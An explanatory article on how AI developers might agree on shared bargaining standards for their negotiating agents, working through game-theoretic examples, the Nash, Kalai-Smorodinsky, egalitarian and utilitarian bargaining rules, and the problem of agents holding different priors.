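# How AI developers could agree on bargaining standards for their agents

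## Why agents that both want a deal can fail to reach one

A bargaining standard for AI agents is a convention, shared by several AI developers, on how their systems negotiate with one another. It could fix how the systems describe their situation, how they choose among acceptable deals, or both. The standard is still a proposal, which researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing suffering on a very large scale, have set out since 2020. Their case starts from the observation in game theory that two parties can each prefer a deal to no deal and still fail to reach one, without either reasoning badly.

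Here, a developer is the company or state that builds an AI system and deploys it to act on the developer's behalf or its users'. Game theorists would call the developer the principal. The agent is the system that negotiates or acts once released. Bargaining means any effort to settle who gets what, whether between trading algorithms, opponents in a lawsuit or rival national AI projects. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses the word in this sense, following the economist Thomas Schelling.

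### A game with two good outcomes

Suppose the agents of two companies have to settle on a contract. There are two drafts, B and S, and each agent signs one without seeing which the other has signed. If they sign the same draft, the companies do business. If they sign different ones, nothing happens. The payoffs, with Agent 1's first, are:

| | Agent 2 signs B | Agent 2 signs S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 signs B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
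| **Agent 1 signs S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They call the game asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, after the story of two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer.

This table illustrates most of the vocabulary of bargaining theory. The disagreement point is what each side gets without an agreement, here (0, 0). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Both contracts are Pareto-optimal, since moving from one to the other always leaves one company worse off. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Agreeing on either contract is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches drafts alone gets zero. A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal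 equilibria over which the parties' preferences conflict.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which Agent 1 signs B with probability 2/3 and Agent 2 signs B with probability 1/3. Neither agent can gain by changing its odds, yet they sign different drafts five times in nine. Their average payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3, so each company gets less than it would from the contract it likes least. Knowing that the agents are in equilibrium therefore does not protect the companies from a bad outcome.

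In a pure coordination game, both matching outcomes give the two sides the same payoffs, say (1, 1). Agents can still fail to coordinate, for instance over a noisy channel, but no developer minds which matching outcome they reach. Stastny and colleagues also consider a symmetric version with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). The two sides' interests conflict here, but the agents can solve the problem by tossing a coin that both can see. Each side then expects 2.5, and any rule that treats the players alike selects the toss.

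With (4, 1) and (2, 2), that consensus is gone. Draft B creates more total value, while Draft S divides the value equally and gives more to whoever gets least. If the first developer trained its agent to maximise the total and the second trained its agent to protect the worse-off party, Agent 1 signs B, Agent 2 signs S, and both companies get nothing. If the developers had chosen the opposite principles, the companies would still get nothing, although each agent would have signed the draft that favours the other side. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases like this, where independently trained agents follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes and each principle is reasonable taken alone.

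In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the contract game, the obstacle is the temptation to cheat. In the version in Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. If the game repeats, players can punish defection later and many more equilibria appear, but according to Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, only the one in which both players cooperate every time is cooperative. The players therefore know what cooperation would look like. In the contract game, no agent is tempted to cheat, because none gains from a mismatch, but the agents lack a common view of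 which cooperative outcome to aim for. Methods that only remove the temptation to cheat would not give them that common view.

### Releasing an agent as a move in a game

Developers could try to resolve this before their agents meet. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, therefore analyzes a game in which the players are the developers and each developer's move is the agent it releases. Ordinary game theory allows this, because an "action" in a game can be a full plan for every contingency or, according to the textbook section *14.2 Representations of Games*, a controller for an agent.

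In Clifton's idealised model, all developers release their agents at the same moment, and the agents act for them from then on. He assumes that each agent's reward function perfectly captures what its developer values. He makes this unrealistic assumption deliberately, to exclude alignment failures and leave only the failures that arise between agents.

Write σᵢ for the agent of developer i, meaning a learning algorithm that turns everything the agent has observed so far into an action. Write σ for the whole collection of agents, σ₋ᵢ for everyone's agents except i's, and Vᵢ(σ) for the long-run payoff that developer i can expect. The agents are in equilibrium if, for every developer i and every alternative agent σᵢ′ it could have released,

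Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

A welfare function w then scores the resulting payoffs, by their sum for example. The guarantee one would like has two parts:

1. The payoffs that the agents produce are optimal according to a welfare function w that the developers accept.
2. The agents are in equilibrium, so no developer would gain by releasing a different one.

Part 1 is meant to ensure that every developer can regard the outcome as fair enough to sign up to. Part 2 makes the arrangement self-enforcing, because a developer that expects the others to keep to the plan has no reason to depart from it. Clifton also describes weaker, more realistic versions, in which the outcome is optimal only relative to the agents' current models of the world, or the guarantee covers only high-stakes encounters.

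Even with an agreed w, the guarantee can fail because the game has too many equilibria. Suppose the contract game repeats indefinitely and both developers want to maximize the product of the two average payoffs. Alternating between B and S achieves this, with averages of 3 and 1.5. But if one agent starts with B and the other starts with S, each follows its half of an equilibrium that is optimal by the agreed function, and if neither can adapt, they mismatch in every round.

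The folk theorems show that players in a repeated game can sustain nearly any pattern of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone, by threatening to punish whoever departs from the pattern. Clifton's post illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If the players alternate swerving, the first averages 1.75 and the second 0.5. To equalise the payoffs at about 0.9 each, the first player has to swerve twelve times for every seven times the second does. The second player might hold out for still better terms, because it can do the first more harm than it can suffer in return. Clifton concludes that nobody can judge an agent's safety in isolation, because whether it behaves safely depends on how other developers' agents approach the same encounter, including what they treat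 as fair.

The guarantee has another gap when agents have private information, such as their real strength or whether they have truly committed to a threat. The standard solution concept for such games, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, requires a common prior, meaning that all parties start from the same probabilities for whatever they cannot observe. Developers working separately have no particular reason to give their agents the same prior.

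A prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence, but Clifton argues that it still makes sense to speak of choosing one, because many priors are reasonable. This is especially true for a system of limited capacity whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Torges suggests that accidents of training, such as the random initial weights or the mix of training partners, could determine which prior an agent ends up with. Later experience may not correct differences between agents' priors, because there is little evidence about another party's private information and that party often has reason to hide it. If one agent means its threat and the other thinks it is bluffing, the first may carry out the threat, which harms both. Besides assigning different probabilities, agents may represent the same situation as different games, as Clifton (2021) points out in *Collaborative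 game specification*.

### Why alignment and bargaining skill are not enough

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly when there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred, and asks why rational actors would end up in one. One might hope that they would not if each AI system does what its developer wants and bargains well.

Torges tests this hope against the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments were both broadly "aligned" with human values, since each would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges argues that if the war had happened, both sides would probably have preferred complete surrender to the result. He also argues that a peaceful settlement would not have been guaranteed even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been superintelligent.

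The history supports only one part of that argument, that a shared fear of the worst outcome does not by itself produce an agreement. It cannot show what superintelligent statesmen would have done, and the real ones did find a way out. The claim about skill therefore rests on the theory. In the contract game, a flawless reasoner signs B if it expects the other side to sign B, and S if it expects S. Skill helps it find the best reply to a given expectation, but when the other side reasons in the same way, skill alone does not determine which expectation to start from.

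Torges expects that some agents will be committed to rejecting offers below their standard of fairness, because this makes them harder to exploit. Rivals could exploit at will an agent that accepted any Pareto-optimal deal, so developers would hardly want to release one. A commitment to reject unfair offers could emerge from competitive training or from imitating people, or a developer could build it in. In his example, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a territory, and a refusal leads to war. If the two sides have different standards of fairness, one can make an offer it considers fair that is still below the minimum the other has committed to accept.

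Agreeing on a standard of fairness first would not necessarily solve the problem, even for more capable agents, because each candidate standard favours somebody and choosing among them is another bargaining problem. Torges describes this regress as incompatibility problems "all the way down". He acknowledges that sufficiently advanced systems may reason their way to principles both can accept, and claims only that training is not guaranteed to select for such reasoning. In a March 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges that superintelligent agents "will often find ways of cooperating".

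Carl Shulman pushed harder on this in a forum exchange with Clifton. He wrote that bargaining problems might lead to mutual destruction in some scenario, but competent AI systems would foresee it and warn their principals with calibrated forecasts. Disaster would then require a complete and irreversible handover to systems that were bad at forecasting it. Clifton, in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, was less sure that leaders would avoid such a handover, because they might see their systems do well in many other domains and wrongly infer that the systems were competent in this one. Shulman makes a strong point about how likely catastrophe is, but it does not supply the missing guarantee, since neither side can tell from a good forecast of deadlock which contract to sign.

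### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah summarised Clifton's post in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He agreed that the problems were hard but preferred to say that what an agent should do depends strongly on who its partner is, which the agent may not understand well. In the comments under the post, he described selecting equilibria and priors as part of the broader problem of not knowing everything about the other player. He argued that the outcome should be relatively good if even one agent knew its partner. He also feared that the language of equilibria would encourage solutions that rely on perfect optimisation and fail in real situations.

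Clifton agreed that knowing one's partner is important and added that developers are in an unusual position because they design both sides of the encounter. In theory, they can coordinate on the strategically important features of their agents to ensure that the agents know whom they are dealing with. He disagreed that the formal treatment was useless. He knew of no good notion of optimal play that doesn't depend on what the other players do, so something has to select among the equilibria, and the formalism shows that Bayesian reasoning does not remove this need.

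Shah's description seems correct but incomplete. Until the developers have settled how their agents will choose, there may be no fact about the partner for either agent to discover. The two framings differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. Another commenter under Clifton's post distinguished coordinating on priors beforehand from coping when nobody has done so, and thought that which was easier would vary from case to case and that some cases would call for both.

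### Where the idea came from

Clifton's research agenda of January 2020 draws heavily on the study of war. It takes up the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for why rational states fight: they cannot commit credibly to a settlement, they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. The agenda largely sets aside the third explanation, using an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that dispute an indivisible territory could run a trusted simulation of the war, award the territory to the simulated winner, and avoid the losses of a real war. This works only if both countries accept the simulator's odds, which again assumes a common prior.

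The post on equilibria and priors followed in April 2020 and listed some possible solutions. Developers could build a single joint agent, coordinate on a whole set of compatible agents, or keep their separate agents and agree only on procedures for choosing among equilibria and setting a common prior, at least in encounters that might escalate. The last option is effectively a bargaining standard, although the term "standards" came later, in the March 2021 overview. There, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that mutually beneficial agreement cannot be guaranteed unless developers coordinate on how their agents model strategic situations and choose among Pareto-optimal agreements, so developers might do well to settle the standards their agents use. Clifton's working paper on agreeing a common model appeared the same month, and Stastny and colleagues addressed the choice among agreements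 that November.

The overview also lists causes of conflict that such a standard would mostly not address. An agent may be unable to commit credibly to a deal, may mistake an innocent action for a betrayal and retaliate, or may not want to find a mutually beneficial agreement.

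## Rules for choosing among acceptable agreements

Two agents that share a rule for choosing among good deals would have no trouble with the contract game. Economists have proposed such rules since the mathematician John Nash published *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash plotted every possible agreement as a point whose coordinates are the two parties' payoffs, marked the disagreement point, and asked which single point the parties should settle on. A selection rule picks one point on every such plot. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes that a rule can be read as a prediction of the agreement negotiators will reach or as advice to them, like an arbitrator's.

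The payoffs are utilities in a technical sense, meaning that a party values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying all of one party's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent.

Nash also assumed that the parties can agree on a lottery. In the contract game, the agents could watch the same random signal and both sign Draft B with probability p and Draft S otherwise. Their expected payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p). As p goes from 0 to 1, these points form a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal, so the agents still have to choose p.

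### Four rules, three answers

Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs from a deal and d₁ and d₂ for the payoffs without one. Nash's rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Maximizing the product can be understood as a rule about concessions. A small concession is worth making if it raises the other side's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers one's own. At (4, 1), if Agent 1 gives up 0.2, or 5% of its gain, Agent 2 gains 0.1, or 10%. At (3, 1.5), the same concession lowers Agent 1's gain and raises Agent 2's by the same 6.7%, so the concessions stop there. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/2. The agents therefore toss a fair coin and expect (3, 1.5).

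In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so including it lowers their total gain from 18 to 17, but it raises the product of their gains from 56 to 60.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different standard in 1975. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most each party could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Their rule picks the Pareto-optimal deal at which both parties get the same fraction of their best possible gain:

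(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

In the contract game, the best possible gains are 4 for Agent 1 and 2 for Agent 2, so Agent 1 must gain twice as much as Agent 2. Solving 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) gives p = 1/2 again, and each agent gets three quarters of its best possible gain.

The egalitarian rule, which Kıbrıs traces to a 1977 paper by Kalai, maximises the smaller of the two gains:

min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂).

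Agent 2 never gains more than Agent 1 in this game, so the smaller gain is always Agent 2's, which is 2 − p. This is largest at p = 0, so the agents sign Draft S, with gains of (2, 2).

The utilitarian rule maximises u₁ + u₂ and ignores the disagreement point. The sum is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so the agents sign Draft B for (4, 1). Stastny and colleagues credit this rule to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi opens the article by conceding that the older idea of welfare, as a sum of utilities that one can intuitively measure and compare, had not withstood criticism.

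A developer that expected to be in Agent 1's position as often as in Agent 2's would still do best under the utilitarian rule, averaging 2.5 per deal, compared with 2.25 under the coin toss and 2 under the egalitarian rule. This argument for the utilitarian rule holds only if units are comparable and roles are evenly distributed. A developer that is usually in Agent 2's position has no reason to accept it.

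### The axioms that separate them

Nash listed conditions that a settlement between rational bargainers should meet, then proved that only maximizing the product of their gains meets all of them. These conditions, which game theorists call axioms, show more clearly than the formulas what two developers would be disagreeing about.

Pareto optimality requires that no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Symmetry requires that the parties gain equally if swapping their positions leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged. Few people object to either axiom. All four rules satisfy both, except that the egalitarian rule can violate Pareto optimality if it requires strictly equal gains. For example, if the only drafts gave the agents gains of (2, 2) and (5, 2), it would choose the first, although the second is better for Agent 1 and no worse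 for Agent 2. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by restricting the egalitarian rule to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

Scale invariance requires that changing the units in which a party's payoffs are measured not change the agreement. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU goods. The candidate wants a high tariff and the EU a low one, both have payoffs that change in proportion to the tariff, and neither gets anything if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff halfway between zero and the maximum. Doubling the numbers that represent the EU's payoffs doesn't change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs, but it makes the EU appear to gain more from each tariff cut. The egalitarian rule equalizes the two parties' gains, so it raises the tariff to two thirds of the maximum.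 The utilitarian rule maximizes their total payoff, so it sets the tariff at zero. Both the egalitarian and utilitarian rules therefore need someone to decide how much one party's payoff counts against the other's.

This also explains why Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree in the contract game. If Agent 2's payoffs are doubled, the drafts yield (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the problem becomes symmetric. Any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance must then give the midpoint. The contract game is asymmetric only if one treats the two agents' original units as comparable.

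Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing deals the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. Suppose the companies' lawyers forbid any lottery that gives Draft B more than an even chance. The fair coin toss is still available, and Nash's rule still selects it. But Agent 1's best possible payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome moves to about (2.57, 1.71). Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a party's best possible payoff should affect the outcome.

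Monotonicity axioms concern how payoffs should change when the options improve. Suppose the lawyers revise Draft B to raise Agent 2's payoff from 1 to 1.4. No option has become worse for either agent, but maximizing Nash's product now selects Draft B itself, so Agent 2 gets 1.4 instead of 1.5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the agents move to (3.25, 1.625) and both benefit. Kalai and Smorodinsky built their rule around a requirement of this kind, which Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity. It says that new options must not hurt one side if they leave the other side's best possible payoff unchanged.

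A stronger version, which Stastny and colleagues call resource monotonicity, requires that improving the options never hurt anyone. Kıbrıs shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lacks this property, although Stastny and colleagues say it has it. The contract game provides a counterexample. If Agent 1's payoff from Draft B rises from 4 to 6, Agent 1's best possible gain grows, the rule shifts the proportions in that agent's favour, and Agent 2 gets about 1.43 instead of 1.5. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian one is resource monotonic. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, show that egalitarian solutions are also the only monotonic ones in games where players can form coalitions, given some weak further axioms.

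| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes, with the restriction above | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | no | yes | no |

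The egalitarian rule looks best on monotonicity, but it can forgo a large gain for one agent to spare the other a small loss. If Draft B gave payoffs of (400, 1.9), the rule would still choose (2, 2), leaving Agent 1 with 398 less so that Agent 2 could keep 0.1 more. Calling this absurd means comparing the two parties' payoffs, which the rule itself requires. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, considers the egalitarian rule hard to justify as an account of how people behave because it is not scale invariant, and concludes that the strong monotonicity axiom is too demanding.

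### When agents follow different rules

Suppose each agent applies its own rule to the contract game, both see the same coin, and neither adjusts to the other. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 utilitarian | Agent 2 egalitarian | Agent 2 Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 egalitarian** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 3, 1.5 |

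The utilitarian and egalitarian agents still never match. An agent that follows the coin matches either of them half the time, and the rest of the time both companies get nothing. If the agents had to name the same value of p before signing anything, every pair with different rules would end at (0, 0). Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agents reach agreement with each other here, but only because of the payoffs in this example. After the revision in which Draft B pays 1.4 to Agent 2, one of them aims at (4, 1.4) and the other at (3.25, 1.625).

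In the symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the rules conflict much less, because every deal that favours one side has a mirror image that favours the other. A fair coin toss between the two outcomes gives each side an expected gain of 2.5, which is the same fraction of its best payoff of 3, and maximises the product of the gains at 6.25. The utilitarian rule ranks all lotteries between the two outcomes equally, since their expected payoffs always sum to 5, so it gives nobody a reason to refuse the toss.

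The agents need a coin that both can see. If they randomise separately, then in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each signs its preferred draft with probability 3/5. They then sign the same draft less than half the time and get an average payoff of 1.2 each, below the 2 that either would get if both signed its less preferred draft. They also need to recognise the game as symmetric, which requires agreement on the payoffs.

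An agent that accepted every offer would avoid all these mismatches, but it could be exploited in the way Torges describes, since a partner that knows the agent will accept 1% of a surplus has no reason to offer more. Less flexible agents have the same weakness. Stastny and colleagues consider an agent that will follow either the utilitarian rule or an inequality-averse one. When it meets an agent that accepts only the inequality-averse rule, it ends up following that rule. An agent that tries to guess its partner's rule and accommodate it can be exploited by any agent that doesn't do the same.

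The developers therefore face a game of Chicken before their agents meet. Suppose each can release an agent that insists on its favourite draft or a flexible one that accepts either, and two flexible agents toss a coin to choose. Against a flexible agent, insisting raises the first developer's payoff from 3 to 4, or the second's from 1.5 to 2. Against an agent that insists, being flexible gives the first developer 2 or the second 1, instead of nothing. Each developer wants its agent to be the one that insists, but if both insist, the companies get nothing.

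A developer can limit how much its agent gives away by making it flexible only among defensible rules. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff, and they argue that no impartial welfare function would select it. An agent can therefore reject a demand for the second equilibrium without being unreasonable. In the contract game, however, this restriction rules out neither draft.

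### Is one rule uniquely rational?

If reasoning alone were enough to identify one rule, sufficiently capable agents would find it independently, and developers would not need to agree on one. Nash's rule is the strongest candidate for such a rule.

Nash's proof can be applied to the contract game in a few steps. Dividing Agent 1's payoffs by 3 and Agent 2's by 1.5 changes nothing if the units carry no meaning. The drafts then give (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3), the coin toss gives (1, 1), and no available deal has payoffs that sum to more than 2. Suppose the parties could instead reach any pair of payoffs summing to 2 or less. This larger problem contains the original and is symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry require (1, 1). That outcome is still available without the extra deals, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the parties should still choose it. In the original units,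 it is (3, 1.5).

Nash's solution can also be derived in other ways. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives it from a model of the negotiation itself as well as from axioms. In the version that Kıbrıs describes, both players name a payoff simultaneously. If their demands are incompatible, the players probably, but not certainly, fall back to disagreement. As the probability of disagreement approaches certainty, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) derives it from two players who each maximise expected utility given their beliefs about the other's strategy, under three conditions on how they form those beliefs. Vartiainen presents a proof that replaces the disputed independence axiom with continuity and a consistency condition: if all but two parties leave with their agreed shares, the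 remaining two should have no reason to change theirs.

The most influential support comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay multiplies its value to them by δ, a number slightly below 1. A responder accepts any offer at least as good as waiting a round and making its own proposal. If the players care only about the size of their slices and the proposer's share is x, the responder's share, 1 − x, must equal δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets 52.6% when δ = 0.9 and 50.25% when δ = 0.99. Rubinstein proved that this kind of game has only one equilibrium free of empty threats, and that the players agree immediately in it.

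Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky connected the model to Nash's rule in 1986. Risk-averse players may not split the pie evenly, but the product of their utilities is the same whichever player makes the offer. As the delay between rounds shrinks, the two players' offers converge on the split where that product is largest, so self-interested players reach the outcome Nash had derived from axioms.

This result depends on the players being equally patient. Vartiainen shows that if their discount rates r₁ and r₂ differ, the limit is a weighted Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains after each is raised to the power 1/r, using that player's own rate. In the contract game, a twofold difference in rates is enough to put the agreement at either end of the line. The weighted solution is (4, 1), the utilitarian outcome, if Agent 1's rate is half Agent 2's, and (2, 2), the egalitarian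 outcome, if Agent 2's rate is half Agent 1's.

With three or more players, the model gives no unique prediction unless the players ignore the history of the talks. Vartiainen notes that they can otherwise sustain any division by threatening to punish whoever deviates. The model also applies only when the parties take turns, so it does not cover agents that sign simultaneously.

Nash's rule also depends heavily on the disagreement point, which the parties can change. Suppose Agent 1's developer can credibly threaten to reduce the other company's payoff by 1 if there is no deal, without reducing its own. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −1), and Nash's solution moves from (3, 1.5) to (4, 1). Even if carrying out the threat would reduce the first developer's own payoff by 0.5, it would still get 3.75 from the agreement, compared with 3 without the threat. Clifton's research agenda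 warns of a race to make such commitments early, like drivers in Chicken hurrying to throw out their steering wheels. If both sides commit to threats, they may both have to carry them out.

The objection also applies to rules other than Nash's. The same threat reduces Agent 2's payoff by about 0.33 under the egalitarian rule and 0.1 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Some economists want a settlement to depend on the parties' alternatives. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses as a main axiom that a player's payoff strictly rises with its own disagreement payoff. A company with a better outside offer arguably should get more, but the formula treats outside offers and threats the same way. The utilitarian rule ignores threats, but it can require a party to accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal.

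Parties can also misrepresent what they want. A party benefits from exaggerating its gains under the utilitarian rule and from understating them under the egalitarian rule. Scale invariance removes both incentives, but parties still have a reason to hide risk aversion, because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give a party more when its opponent is more risk-averse. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, a candidate country that admits to being risk-averse gets a tariff of one third under Nash's rule, but it could have gotten one half by posing as risk-neutral.

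The uniqueness proof supports Nash's rule only if its axioms are accepted. Nash described symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill, which is an assumption about the parties. Without it, the proof yields every weighted Nash solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity and proved their own rule unique. Kalai gave up scale invariance for a stronger monotonicity axiom and proved the egalitarian rule unique. Each theorem shows that its axioms lead to one rule, but not that a rational agent must accept those axioms. Kıbrıs observes that different applications may call for different axioms.

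Maximising the total also requires a choice, because each party's payoff must be given a weight. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties that build one machine to serve them both, and proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected payoffs. In the contract game, this sum is highest under Draft B if Agent 2's weight is less than twice Agent 1's and under Draft S if it is more, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing the contract. Critch also shows that fixed weights stop working when the parties hold different beliefs.

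One argument for Nash's rule is based on a game in which the parties bargain over the rules themselves. In this game, which the economist Eric van Damme analysed in 1986, each player declares a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, neither player may receive more than its own rule would have given it, and the players apply both rules again to what remains. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to declare Nash's rule. This would resolve normative disagreement if developers already accepted van Damme's procedure for handling conflicts between rules. But the procedure is itself a convention, and a developer that expected to do worse under Nash's rule could object to the procedure for the same reason.

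Nash's rule is therefore a good candidate for two developers who want to agree on a convention but refuse to compare their utilities. A developer that builds the rule into its agent without such an agreement still risks that its rival has not found the same axioms convincing.

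## Agreeing on a model of the situation

To apply Nash's rule, an agent has to estimate what each side would get without a deal. Two agents that both use the rule can therefore make incompatible demands if their estimates differ.

Suppose agents A and B both claim a prize worth 10. They can split it in any proportion or fight over it, for instance in court. The winner of a fight takes everything, and fighting costs each side 1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from a fight and won't accept less. B puts its own chance at 0.6, so it won't accept less than 5. Together they demand at least 11, so no split of 10 satisfies both.

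Each agent nevertheless thinks that a good deal is available. A believes that B has only a 0.3 chance of winning and should expect 2 from a fight, which leaves 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 to share. B believes that A has only a 0.4 chance and should expect 3, which also leaves 2. Nash's rule divides this surplus equally, with the following results:

| | A's chance of winning | A expects from a fight | B expects from a fight | Split under Nash's rule (A, B) |
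|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's model** | 0.7 | 6 | 2 | 7, 3 |
| **B's model** | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Shared model** | 0.55 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5, 4.5 |

Neither agent has misapplied the rule, but each would rather fight than accept the other's proposal.

If both put A's chance at 0.55, midway between their estimates, A needs at least 4.5 and B at least 3.5, which leaves 2 to divide. Both prefer any split that gives A between 4.5 and 6.5 to a fight, so they still need a rule for selecting one. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give A 5.5 and B 4.5. The utilitarian rule doesn't favor any split, since every split adds up to 10. But an agent whose developer thought each side should get half of a disputed prize would hold out for 5 and 5.

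### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Write V for the value of the prize, c_A and c_B for the costs of fighting, and p_A and p_B for the chance that each agent gives itself. A split that both prefer to fighting, or at least find no worse, exists only if V covers the two minimum demands, which simplifies to

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ (c_A + c_B) / V.

The left side is zero when the agents agree on the odds and grows as they become jointly overconfident. The right side is the two sides' combined cost of a fight as a share of the prize. In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2. If a fight cost each side 1.5, exactly one split would work, with 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If it cost each side 5 or more, some split would work whatever the agents believed.

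Differing models therefore matter least in the most destructive conflicts, but only if the agents will accept any deal that is better for them than fighting. When both sides have the same costs, Nash's rule gives each agent a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning. If each agent insists on the share its own model implies, they can agree only if p_A + p_B is at most 1, however costly the fight. Suppose A and B put their own chances of winning a prize of 10 at 0.6 and 0.5. Both would do better with any split that gives A between 5 and 6 than by fighting, but they can miss such a deal because they apply the same rule rigidly to different models, so A insists on 6 and B insists on 5.

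### Why agents start from different beliefs

Game theorists usually treat disagreement about the odds as a difference in information. In the framework that Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, each player has a type, which represents everything it knows that the others don't. Chance draws the types from the common prior, which all the players know. Each player sees its own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types are. This setup is a Bayesian game. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player can do better on average by changing its action:

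E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ(tᵢ), a₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ].

Here t lists everyone's types, aᵢ(tᵢ) is player i's action when its type is tᵢ, aᵢ′ is any alternative action, and a₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) lists the other players' actions. Both averages use the common prior, updated on player i's own type.

Suppose in the prize example that B may be strong or weak, and only B knows which. A wins with probability 0.4 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one. If the common prior makes the two equally likely, A puts its chance of winning at 0.55. If A then learned that B had good grounds to put its own chance at 0.6, A would conclude that B was strong and lower its estimate to 0.4. Agents with a common prior can't continue to disagree once they have pooled all their evidence, but agents with different priors can.

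Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a belief but not which belief to start with. Suppose A and B have fought three times and A won twice. One agent initially treated every possible win rate for A as equally likely, so it now estimates A's chance of winning at 3/5, or 0.6. The other initially expected an even match, as confidently as if it had watched twenty fights with ten wins each, so its estimate is 12/23, or about 0.52. Neither has made a mistake. After 3,000 fights with 2,000 wins for A, both estimates would be close to 0.67, but agents are unlikely to have such a long record of the encounters that could do the most damage.

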